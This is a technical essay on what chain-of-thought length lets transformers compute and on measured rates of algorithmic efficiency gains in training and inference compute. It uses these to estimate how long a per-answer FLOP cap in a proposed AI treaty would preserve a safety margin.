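When a model writes a chain of thought, it reads each new token as part of the input for its next pass. A chain of T tokens therefore allows T passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. If t(n) is the number of chain tokens for an input of length n, they prove that

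TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

Here ⊆ means "is included in". CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with about t(n) chain tokens, and TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. The right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. So a transformer can reproduce a Turing machine's work using about one token per step. A Turing machine can also reproduce the transformer's work, but the number of steps it needs grows roughly as the square of the chain length or of the input length.

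A chain of logarithmic length has roughly 20 tokens for an input of a million. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with such a chain can solve only problems in L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two points is probably outside L. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic chain would help. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Li and colleagues that such a chain adds nothing beyond TC0.

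If its chain of reasoning can grow in proportion to the input, a transformer can track any process that has a fixed number of possible states and updates its state at each token. With a chain of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Some fixed-depth transformer can therefore solve any given yes-or-no problem that an efficient program can solve, if it generates enough tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical, and a compute cap makes the number of runs matter even more.

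Their constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, get closer to real models by keeping the standard form of attention and rounding the model's internal numbers heavily, but they let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the text length. The model still writes about one token per Turing machine step. If it may also summarise its progress and discard the earlier text, the text it must keep grows only with the memory the task needs. In their experiments, small models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard Sudokus, while models of the same size that kept one long chain failed beyond a certain length. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that proving suitable weights exist doesn't mean training will find them.

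### How long the chain has to be

The results so far show what a chain of a given length makes possible. To judge the effect of a compute cap, we also need to know the shortest chain that solves a problem. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, study this for parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The obvious chain gives the parity after each bit. For 1011, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1. This uses one token per bit, and Amiri and colleagues prove that no chain can be shorter by more than a constant factor as the string grows.

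The theorem assumes unique hard attention, where each attention head reads only the position with the highest score, rather than taking a weighted average over all the positions it can see, as in an ordinary transformer. This makes it possible to fix some input bits so that the heads ignore others. The proof first fixes a small share of the input bits so that every number the network computes while reading the string depends on at most c of the bits that are still free. The constant c depends on the number of layers and heads, but not on the length of the string. Fixing another c × H × L bits, where H is the number of heads per layer and L the number of layers, is then enough to make one chain token the same for all remaining inputs.

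To make a whole chain of T tokens constant, it is enough to fix at most T × c × H × L bits of the string. If T grows more slowly than the string's length, a long enough string still has free bits, and the chain and its answer don't depend on them. Flipping one free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must sometimes be wrong.

The same method gives linear lower bounds on chain length for finding the median of N numbers and for computing the middle digit of a product of two N-digit binary numbers. The median bound is tight because a chain can list the smaller half of the numbers in order. The paper's shortest chain for multiplication uses the Fourier transform and has length proportional to N log N. For a network with E links and V points, deciding whether one point can reach another takes a chain of at least about E log V tokens, and breadth-first search achieves this.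 The proof turns a bit string into a network with an "even" and an "odd" point at each position. Links cross between even and odd points wherever the bit is 1, so the first even point leads to the last even point exactly when the string has an even number of 1s.

Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on parity, with strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the chain contained every running parity or about every third one, and failed when it contained fewer. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote chains that grew at least linearly with input length on parity, multiplication and median. DeepSeek-R1 multiplied by the school method and did much worse on numbers with ten or more digits. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they can't show that shorter chains are impossible.

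Ordinary attention could in principle do better, because parity belongs to TC0. Theorists have constructed transformers with ordinary attention that compute parity without a chain. Training rarely finds such solutions for long strings, apparently because changing any one bit changes the answer and only very precisely tuned weights work. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some realistic transformer could learn to solve any of their tasks with a much shorter chain. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) goes too far in claiming that transformers provably can't compute parity at any scale. It cites a 2020 result by Michael Hahn that concerns hard attention and extends to ordinary attention only under extra assumptions. Under a different assumption, that the precision of the model's numbers stays fixed as the string grows, transformers can't compute parity without a chain,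 and one pass does hardly better than guessing on long random strings.

### Limits on the flow of information

Tomlinson and colleagues instead assume a limit on how much information can pass from the beginning of a text to the rest of it while the model produces one token. In their model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), wherever the text is split, the later part can receive only a summary of *a* bits, made without knowledge of what follows, and *b* individual tokens from the earlier part. Both *a* and *b* stay fixed as the text grows.

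Under these conditions, Tomlinson and colleagues prove that three tasks need chains whose length is at least proportional to that of the input. The tasks are majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s), reachability in a network, and triplet matching (whether the last number in a list and some two earlier ones add up to a multiple of a given number). They construct more than 2^a different beginnings, so at least two must have the same summary. They fill the beginnings with decoy tokens that attract the model's attention, then pick an ending that gives the two texts with the same summary different correct answers. The model gets identical information in both cases, so it writes the same chain and answers one of them wrongly.

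Parity is easy in the BAPO model because the rest of the computation needs only one bit from the beginning of the input, the parity of that part. Parity therefore requires a chain of thought as long as the input under hard attention, but essentially none under BAPO. Neither model fully describes a real transformer, and a regulator's list of hard tasks would depend on which model the regulator used.

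BAPO is also unrealistically powerful because it puts no limit on how the summary is computed. Once the chain contains a second copy of the input, a BAPO can answer any yes-or-no question about it, including questions that no computer can answer. This takes n + 1 tokens, so the basic model cannot yield a lower bound above n + 1 for yes-or-no questions. Tomlinson and colleagues use a stricter version to estimate how many tokens are enough.

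They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the three tasks at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 cases at each size. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly linearly with size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, but got only about three-quarters of the larger majority cases right. But when they turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for a written chain of 200 words, it did almost perfectly on triplet matching and reachability at that size. A model can therefore use far more tokens by default than it needs.

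None of the lower bounds on chain length for these tasks grows much faster than linearly with the length of the input. Amiri and colleagues explain that a quadratic bound would imply a similar bound for Turing machines with several tapes, and theorists have been unable to prove such a bound even for NP-complete problems. This matters for regulation because many dangerous requests would be short. If a task description is a thousand tokens long, a linear bound may require only a chain of similar length, which takes very little compute.

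### What a model loses without its chain

He and colleagues study what trained models can do without the content of their chains. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that TC0 circuits of a given depth and size can reach on it. Their main theorem covers a model that has finished its chain but must answer after someone replaces the chain with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on its content. The model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however its developer trained it, because producing the filler and running one last pass are both shallow computations, and a constant number of shallow computations in a row is still shallow.

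The test task uses the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, a group called A5. The model receives a list of n rearrangements and must name the single rearrangement that results from applying them all in order. The order matters, so counting how often each rearrangement occurs isn't enough. Assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, the ceiling on accuracy approaches 1/60, the success rate of random guessing, as n grows.

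Small transformers trained to write out the running result as a chain perfectly solved sequences of rearrangements of every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the models' chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for guessing. Models that never wrote a chain could follow the rearrangements for about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Extra layers can therefore substitute for part of a chain, and a cap on total FLOP doesn't fix the number of layers.

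The theorem does not explain some of the failures. Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, stayed at chance, probably because training failed. A chain half as long as the input still grows with the input, so the theorem allows it to work, and a four-layer network that can follow 30 rearrangements has the depth to combine two. The open-weight Qwen3 models received the A5 problem in words. With its full chain, the largest model answered 62 per cent of the four-step problems correctly. Without the chain, no model exceeded 3 per cent at any length. The ceiling can't explain this result either, because the models did equally badly on two other groups whose ceiling is 100 per cent.

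Without their chains of thought, open models scored 52 to 82 percentage points lower on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the AIME competition. Nobody knows the highest possible score on either benchmark. The drops show how much these models rely on their chains, but not whether a different model could answer in one pass.

### Parity under a cap of 10^15 FLOP

Suppose a cap allows 10^15 FLOP per answer and a model uses 10^10 weights for each token. At about 2 FLOP per weight, a token costs 2 × 10^10 FLOP, so the cap allows

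10^15 / (2 × 10^10) = 50,000 tokens

The true number is somewhat lower, because this estimate leaves out the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of the text. If the model solves parity by reading each bit as one token and writing one running parity per bit, it uses two tokens per bit and can handle strings of up to 25,000 bits. If it writes only every third running parity, as some of Amiri and colleagues' models could, it can handle up to 37,500 bits.

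These figures come from known methods. The lower bound is far too weak to give them, because its constant c grows so quickly with the number of layers. In the published proof, each layer replaces c with at least c × (2^c + 1), even with one head per layer. Starting from 1, c becomes 3, then 27, then about 3.6 billion. For a three-layer model, the proof rules out a 50,000-token chain only for strings of more than 500 trillion bits. A better proof might lower that number, but for now the theorem shows how the required chain length grows without giving a usable limit for a particular cap.

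Reading the string also uses tokens, so even a transformer that needed no chain could handle at most 50,000 bits, at one token per bit. When a cap counts input tokens, a linear lower bound on the chain's length therefore raises the minimum number of tokens a task needs by only a constant factor. In reply to a similar objection, Amiri and colleagues say that constant factors can still be substantial in practice.

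An ordinary program for parity keeps a single bit in memory and flips it whenever it reads a 1. If we count one operation per bit as one FLOP, the same cap covers a string of 10^15 bits, 40 billion times as long as the transformer's 25,000. B(C) for parity is therefore at least this high. The cap does impose the 25,000-bit limit, but only on a transformer that has to work through the string in its own text.

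A model that is allowed to run code can get around the limit while staying within the compute cap. Writing a 100-token program takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the budget, and almost all the rest is available for running it. The string has to go straight to the program, because passing it through the model would take 20 billion FLOP per bit. Amiri and colleagues name tool use as a possible way around their bounds, and Tomlinson and colleagues leave it out of their model. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites evidence that language models using chain of thought carry out symbolic steps less well than external solvers do.

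Changing the architecture can also remove the need for a chain. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a transformer can compute parity in one pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. It combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 16 rounds for 50,000 bits. Some state-space models, which carry a running state from one token to the next, can compute parity with a fixed number of layers. A transformer can also run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such looped transformers can do everything a deterministic chain of thought can do with as many repetitions as the chain has steps, and strictly more when that number is logarithmic. For the A5 problem, as He and colleagues point out, the number of repetitions must still grow with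 the input. But the repetitions need not produce any text, so a limit on the number of tokens wouldn't restrict them, and a limit on FLOP would restrict them only through the compute each repetition uses.

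## Measured trends in the compute needed for a fixed capability

A model that runs code or repeats its layers can do with little compute what another transformer does with a long chain of text. Developers keep finding such savings, and several research groups have tried to measure how quickly they reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. They choose a level, look for models that reached it at different dates, and compare how much compute those models used. Let U(L, t) be the least compute with which any method known at date t reaches level L. The minimum compute C*(L) also covers unknown methods, so it is never above U(L, t). A regulator who knew how fast U falls could estimate how long a compute cap would keep models below level L if methods kept improving at the usual pace.

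U should measure inference compute when the cap is on running a system. But the longest series of measurements is of training compute, and most of the newer series measure dollars.

### Training compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on two standard collections of English text. Most of the authors worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They added terms for progress over time to the usual scaling law. In simplified form,

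loss ≈ E + A/(N × e^(pt))^α + B/(D × e^(qt))^β

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data and t the date in years. The rates p and q express how much more a weight and a training token are worth each year because of better methods, and the other letters are constants. To keep the loss the same, a developer can shrink N by a factor of e^p and D by a factor of e^q each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so it falls by a factor of e^(p+q). Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, which is a fall of about 2.8× a year.

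Sources give different confidence intervals for this result. The paper's abstract gives a 95 per cent interval of around 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the more exact figures of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the "2-6x per year" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to be a rounded version of these. Anson Ho, the first author, later listed the same study with an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). According to a note there, he recalculated the interval with updated data but kept the original central estimate.

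Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty. The model assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which Ho now calls clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods, and so underestimates the rate. It overestimates the rate if developers with less compute have the best methods. Ho reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill in which true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, and describes this as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also suggest that the gains are much smaller in small models than in large ones.

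Loss on a fixed text is a narrow measure, but most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted 1,324 scores. They then related a model's ability Q to its training compute T:

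Q = k ln T + b

Here k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the training method. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since models in one family share their data and algorithms. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same ability a year later with less compute by a factor of

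e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

Ho and colleagues report this as 6× a year, with estimates from 1× to 50×. Most of the spread comes from k. The estimate is 4× a year using the Llama 2 models and 20× using the Llama 3.1 models, and they don't know why the gap is so large. If they follow the models with the highest b at each date, which are the most efficient but not necessarily the most capable, the central estimate rises to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

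Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the usual compute totals omit the training of the larger model. They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25. They say that the assumption may be wrong and that they lack the data to test it.

The highest of the well-known training estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who is also first author on MIRI's draft treaty. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed for a capability after somebody has first reached it. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score thresholds, he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than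 any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute.

The median of the twelve slopes is 16× a year. Scher also calculates an average, using weights he chose by judgement, and gets 57×, which he rounds to 60×. The individual thresholds give slopes from 2× to about 30,000×, and without the highest one the weighted average would be about 25×. Scher includes distilled models and further training after the initial run, both of which tend to raise the rate compared with the 2024 paper. For the coming year he expects about 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. Ho's best guess for all training compute is 10×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×, though he says this guess could easily change.

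*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60× a year for the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability. It concludes that training thresholds would have to come down as methods improve. To prevent the same capability a year later, the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 3.3 × 10^23 at the slow end of that range and to 1.7 × 10^22 at the fast end.

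### The price of running a model

Companies rarely disclose how many operations their models perform, but they do publish prices. The price of having a model carry out a task is roughly

price = tokens × FLOP per token × cost of a FLOP × markup

Only the first two factors count toward a FLOP cap. The third depends on the chips and how fully the provider uses them, and the fourth depends on competition.

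Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They took each model's lowest available price per token from archived web pages and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark. They discarded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. The price fell 5× to 10× a year on competition mathematics and on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, their largest sample, with 138 prices from 93 models. A much smaller sample for software engineering tasks gave a similar but far less certain rate.

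Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis for open-weight models alone to isolate the contribution of algorithms. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided the result by the yearly improvement in chips per dollar, which left about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports 3.22× for GPQA-Diamond, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. This is probably the published rate closest to what a regulator with an inference cap needs.

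*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues), compared the mid-2025 prices of models released at different dates, so that every model ran on up-to-date hardware. The price of the cheapest open models within a band of scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 7 to 28 a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8. A regression that included the other open models gave a factor of only 3 to 4. The researchers settled on a range of 3 to 10.

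*Densing Law of LLMs* (Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses model size instead of prices. It estimates how many weights a reference model would need to match a given model's scores, then divides that by the given model's actual number of weights. The highest ratio among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, which is growth of roughly 11× a year. If a model uses all its weights for every token, the FLOP per token needed for a given score fall at the same rate. The law doesn't cover the number of tokens in an answer, which can rise at the same time.

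That number can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives three reasons why a given capability gets cheaper to run: smaller models come to match larger ones (partly through distillation), software lowers the cost of each token, and later models may need fewer passes to reach the same result. A measurement of the full inference cost should include all three. Ruiloba Portilla's study of inference scaling reports that the cost of running one benchmark index fell 73-fold per year. This is the steepest of the headline inference rates, but because it measures cost, it also reflects changes in chips and markups.

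The price data also show how fast scores rise at constant spending. Gundlach and colleagues find that on GPQA-Diamond, scores at a constant cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. The rest of the improvement accompanied more expensive runs, and the cost of running frontier models rose by 3× to 18× a year. Higher spending explained much less of the improvement on mathematics and software. So a limit on inference compute would probably have slowed recent progress on science questions considerably. The comparison understates the effect of holding FLOP constant, because a constant number of dollars bought more FLOP each year.

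### Why the rates disagree

Many of the quoted rates measure different things. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives two examples. The price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test fell by more than 280× in two years, or about 17× a year. The compute needed to train a model that matches AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7× a year. As the paper notes, the two figures are not directly comparable, because one is the price of using a language model and the other is the compute for training an image classifier.

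A price can fall even when the number of operations stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues count as algorithmic progress some techniques that don't strictly save FLOP, such as quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, and better scheduling of requests. Speculative decoding, another popular technique, has a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which saves time but usually adds operations. A provider can pass all these savings on to customers, but none of these techniques necessarily lets a system do more under a FLOP cap.

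The correction for hardware is also rough. *The Price of Progress* uses an improvement of about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. With the newer figure, the 3.22× for science questions becomes about 2.8×. Both corrections count a chip's operations per second, but its speed in inference also depends on its memory and connections to other chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips for running agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while their compute capacity had grown 2.6×. If a similar gap existed in 2024 and 2025, part of the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms came from better chips.

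Some studies measure the price per token, and others measure the price per task. Epoch AI tracked token prices at fixed scores on six benchmarks and found that they fell by between 9× and 900× a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of advanced science questions fell by 40× a year. A reasoning model may be cheap per token but expensive per answer because it uses many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why they found slower declines. They also used far more models and began in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period.

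Even within a single study, the measured trend depends heavily on the capability level chosen. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7× a year. One possible reason is that the first model to reach a new level is often built wastefully, and the easy savings come soon afterwards. The records for high levels are also short, and extrapolating from them can produce absurd results. Ho's review gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that ratio continued every month for a year, the total reduction in compute would be 5^12, or about 244 million times. Ho doubts that the difference between the two models reflects a real advance in method.

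Leaving out one model can also change the estimated trend. The 30,000× figure in Scher's table is for a threshold of 45 on the index, and that series starts with Grok 3 in February 2025. OpenAI's o1 reached the threshold earlier and may well have used less compute, but Scher left it out because there is no good estimate of its training compute. If o1 did use less, including it would remove Grok 3 from the series and make the slope gentler.

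In the comments on Scher's essay, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah withdrew the claim, but noted that the change in the average was still large for removing two models, and that probably only one of them caused it. He still considers 3× too low for catch-up. His own forecast implied that the compute needed to reach a particular score would fall almost 13× over the following year, though he expected that to overstate the progress in algorithms, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks.

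Competition explains some of the fastest price falls. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden drop in the price of closed models that scored between 40 and 60 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with no matching drop among open models. A company can lower its model's price by cutting its profit margin, without reducing the compute the model needs, but only until the price reaches the cost.

Finally, the measured rate depends on which models a study compares. The lowest price at each date falls faster than the typical price, and the rates in *The Price of Progress* shrink by almost a factor of two when all models are included. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) relates the list prices of all models on sale from January 2025 to July 2026 to their capability. It estimates that the price of a given capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.1 to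 2.4. Token prices for the same models, tracked from month to month, fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Providers seldom cut the price of an existing model, and nearly all of the gain comes when a better one appears at a similar price. These averages are useful to an economist studying what customers pay, but a regulator should focus more on the most efficient methods, because one system that uses them is enough to defeat a cap.

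### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose the best current method needs 10^18 FLOP for some dangerous task, and a regulator allows only 10^15 FLOP per answer. The margin M is the first number divided by the second, here 1,000. If the compute needed by the best known method falls by a factor of r each year, that method fits under the cap after

t = log M / log r

years. At 3× a year this is 3/0.477, or about 6.3 years. At 10× a year it is 3 years. The ends of the 90 per cent interval for science questions, 1.54× and 6.75×, give very different answers.

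| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 1,000-fold margin is gone | Margin needed to last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54× | 16 | 75 |
| 3× | 6.3 | 59,000 |
| 6.75× | 3.6 | 200 million |
| 10× | 3 | 10 billion |

The time gained grows only with the logarithm of the margin. If methods improve 3× a year, lowering the cap by another factor of ten adds 2.1 years. The regulator could instead lower the cap every year at the same pace as methods improve. A cap that starts at 10^15 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year would be about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP after ten years, too little for the 10-billion-weight model in the parity example to write even one token.

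The formula assumes a constant rate. If methods improved by 3× a year for two years and by 9× a year after that, the 1,000-fold margin would last about 4.1 years. Improvement also tends to come in jumps. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that quality-adjusted prices fall in the months when new models enter the market, so the margin could disappear before or after the date a smooth curve predicts.

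The training rates do not belong in this formula, although the figures look interchangeable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three rates: Epoch AI's halving of training compute every 8 months; a guess by Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, of about 4× a year, or a halving every 6 months; and the 3× a year from *The Price of Progress*, or a halving every 7½ months. Epoch AI's rate is for building a model, while the rate from *The Price of Progress* is for running one.

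A reduction in training compute may reduce inference compute by less, or not at all. If better data lets a model of the same size reach the same score after a third of the training, training compute falls by 3×, but each answer takes as much compute as before. If the developer instead follows the usual practice of increasing model size in proportion to training data, model size and compute per token grow as the square root of training compute. A training gain of 3× a year then becomes an inference gain of √3, or about 1.7×, a year, and the 1,000-fold margin lasts 12.6 years instead of the 6.3 it would last at the training rate.

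The error can also go the other way. A developer may train a small model for longer than usual, which raises the training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. A reasoning model may need less training compute for a given score because it uses more compute when it answers, so the training series shows a gain even though the inference compute for that score has risen. Shah raised this as an objection to Scher's estimate, and it affects any series that spans the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

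*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools the training and inference measurements because the 2024 training estimate of 2.7× a year is close to the inference estimate of 3.22×. This agreement is weak evidence that the two are the same quantity. The inference estimate's interval of 1.54× to 6.75× also includes the square root of 2.7, about 1.6, so these data don't settle whether inference compute falls as fast as training compute or only half as fast on a logarithmic scale. A regulator should treat training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate quantities, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does in its model.

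### What the trends leave out

Even perfect inference measurements over time would track only U(L, t), the compute that the best known method requires. They would therefore give a falling upper bound on C*(L), but no lower bound.

The compute needed for a fixed capability can't keep falling exponentially forever. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, a task that needs 10^18 FLOP today would need less than one operation after 38 years, which is impossible. The measured trends don't show where the decline will slow or stop, so a regulator can't use them to tell whether the requirement will stop falling at a thousandth of today's level or at a billionth.

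A slowdown in these trends would not prove that they had reached a limit. Progress on multiplication also seemed to be over before Karatsuba discovered a faster method. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues thought that the fastest price declines were already slowing, but that conventional techniques could still improve. Scher thinks his rates, if they are relevant evidence at all, suggest that researchers are not running out of ideas.

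The studies also depend on models that somebody has released or described. If a company has a secret method that needs less compute, the published figure for U is too high. No published figure exists for a dangerous ability that no system has yet shown. The calculation above assumed a task that needs 10^18 FLOP, but a regulator who wants to act before anyone has built such a system would have to guess that number. If the guess were 1,000 times too high, there would be no margin from the start.

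## Experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Trends across released models can't show which changes produced the savings, because each model differs from the last in design, data and compute. An experiment can change one of these and keep the rest the same. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that training methods for language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain that Gundlach's team could account for appears only when a developer uses a lot of compute. If this holds generally, a low limit on training compute restrains capability more than the average trends suggest.

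### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights. Training it takes roughly 10^15 FLOP, a billionth of the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and measured how many times as much compute the weaker version needed to reach the same loss. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain, so a method with a gain of 3× needs a third of the compute that the older method does.

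| Component | Newer version and the one it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights | AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text | rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
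| Activation function, a non-linear step inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm instead of layernorm | 1.09× |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate during training | best of three common schedules | under 1.05× |

Each of these changes saves less than half the compute, and together they save less than the separate results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer that combined the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern network would be 3.55× as efficient as the Retro one, but the gain measured from fitted curves was 1.33×. (Individual training runs give 2.7×.) They compare testing an old component in a modern network to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T, so the test would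 exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Language models also switched to a new architecture during this period. Before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, most were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. At the small scale of these tests, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer.

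Some innovations are hard to test in such a small network, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their weights for each token, up to 3× for better data, and 1.68× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even if all of these multiply, the total is

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.68 ≈ 80

A developer limited to 10^15 FLOP gained less than 100× over the whole period, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

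### How the gap widens with compute

To see what happens with more compute, the team trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million. For each design they fitted the curve

loss = 1.9 + a × T^(−b)

where T is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of training removes. If two designs have the same b, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute. The transformer's b was larger. Suppose a transformer trained with T FLOP matches an LSTM trained with g times as much. Setting the two losses equal gives

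g = k × T^(b_transformer / b_LSTM − 1)

where k is a constant. The exponent is positive, so the transformer's advantage g grows with compute.

At a loss of 5.3 the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times. If the curves continue, the gap would be about 77 times at the scale of 2017 models. The modern and Retro transformers had almost the same b, so the smaller changes since 2017 seem to help about equally at every scale tested.

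How developers divide compute between model size and data also came to matter more as they scaled up. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and used about the same training compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes do about equally well at the scale Kaplan's team tested. The DeepMind recipe's advantage grows at larger scales but stays below 10× over most of the range up to 10^24 FLOP. The DeepMind recipe also helps under a cap on inference compute, because Chinchilla uses about a quarter as much compute per token as Gopher.

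The team then extended its curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable 2023 model on the team's trend line. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's recipe accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7×, and everything else for about 2.6×. The product of the unrounded factors is 3,360×. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, the first two changes, whose gains depend on compute scale, make up 88 per cent of the 3,360×, and the 3,360× makes up about 81 per cent of the 22,000×.

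*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a higher total in its abstract when it appeared at the ICML conference in 2026: 6,930×, with close to 90 per cent from scale-dependent changes. Most of the difference comes from the LSTM gap at 2023 scale, which was 725× in that earlier calculation. The measured gaps rose slightly between the versions, from 6.28× to 7.9× and from 26× to 29×. A modest change in the fitted curves therefore halved the extrapolated result.

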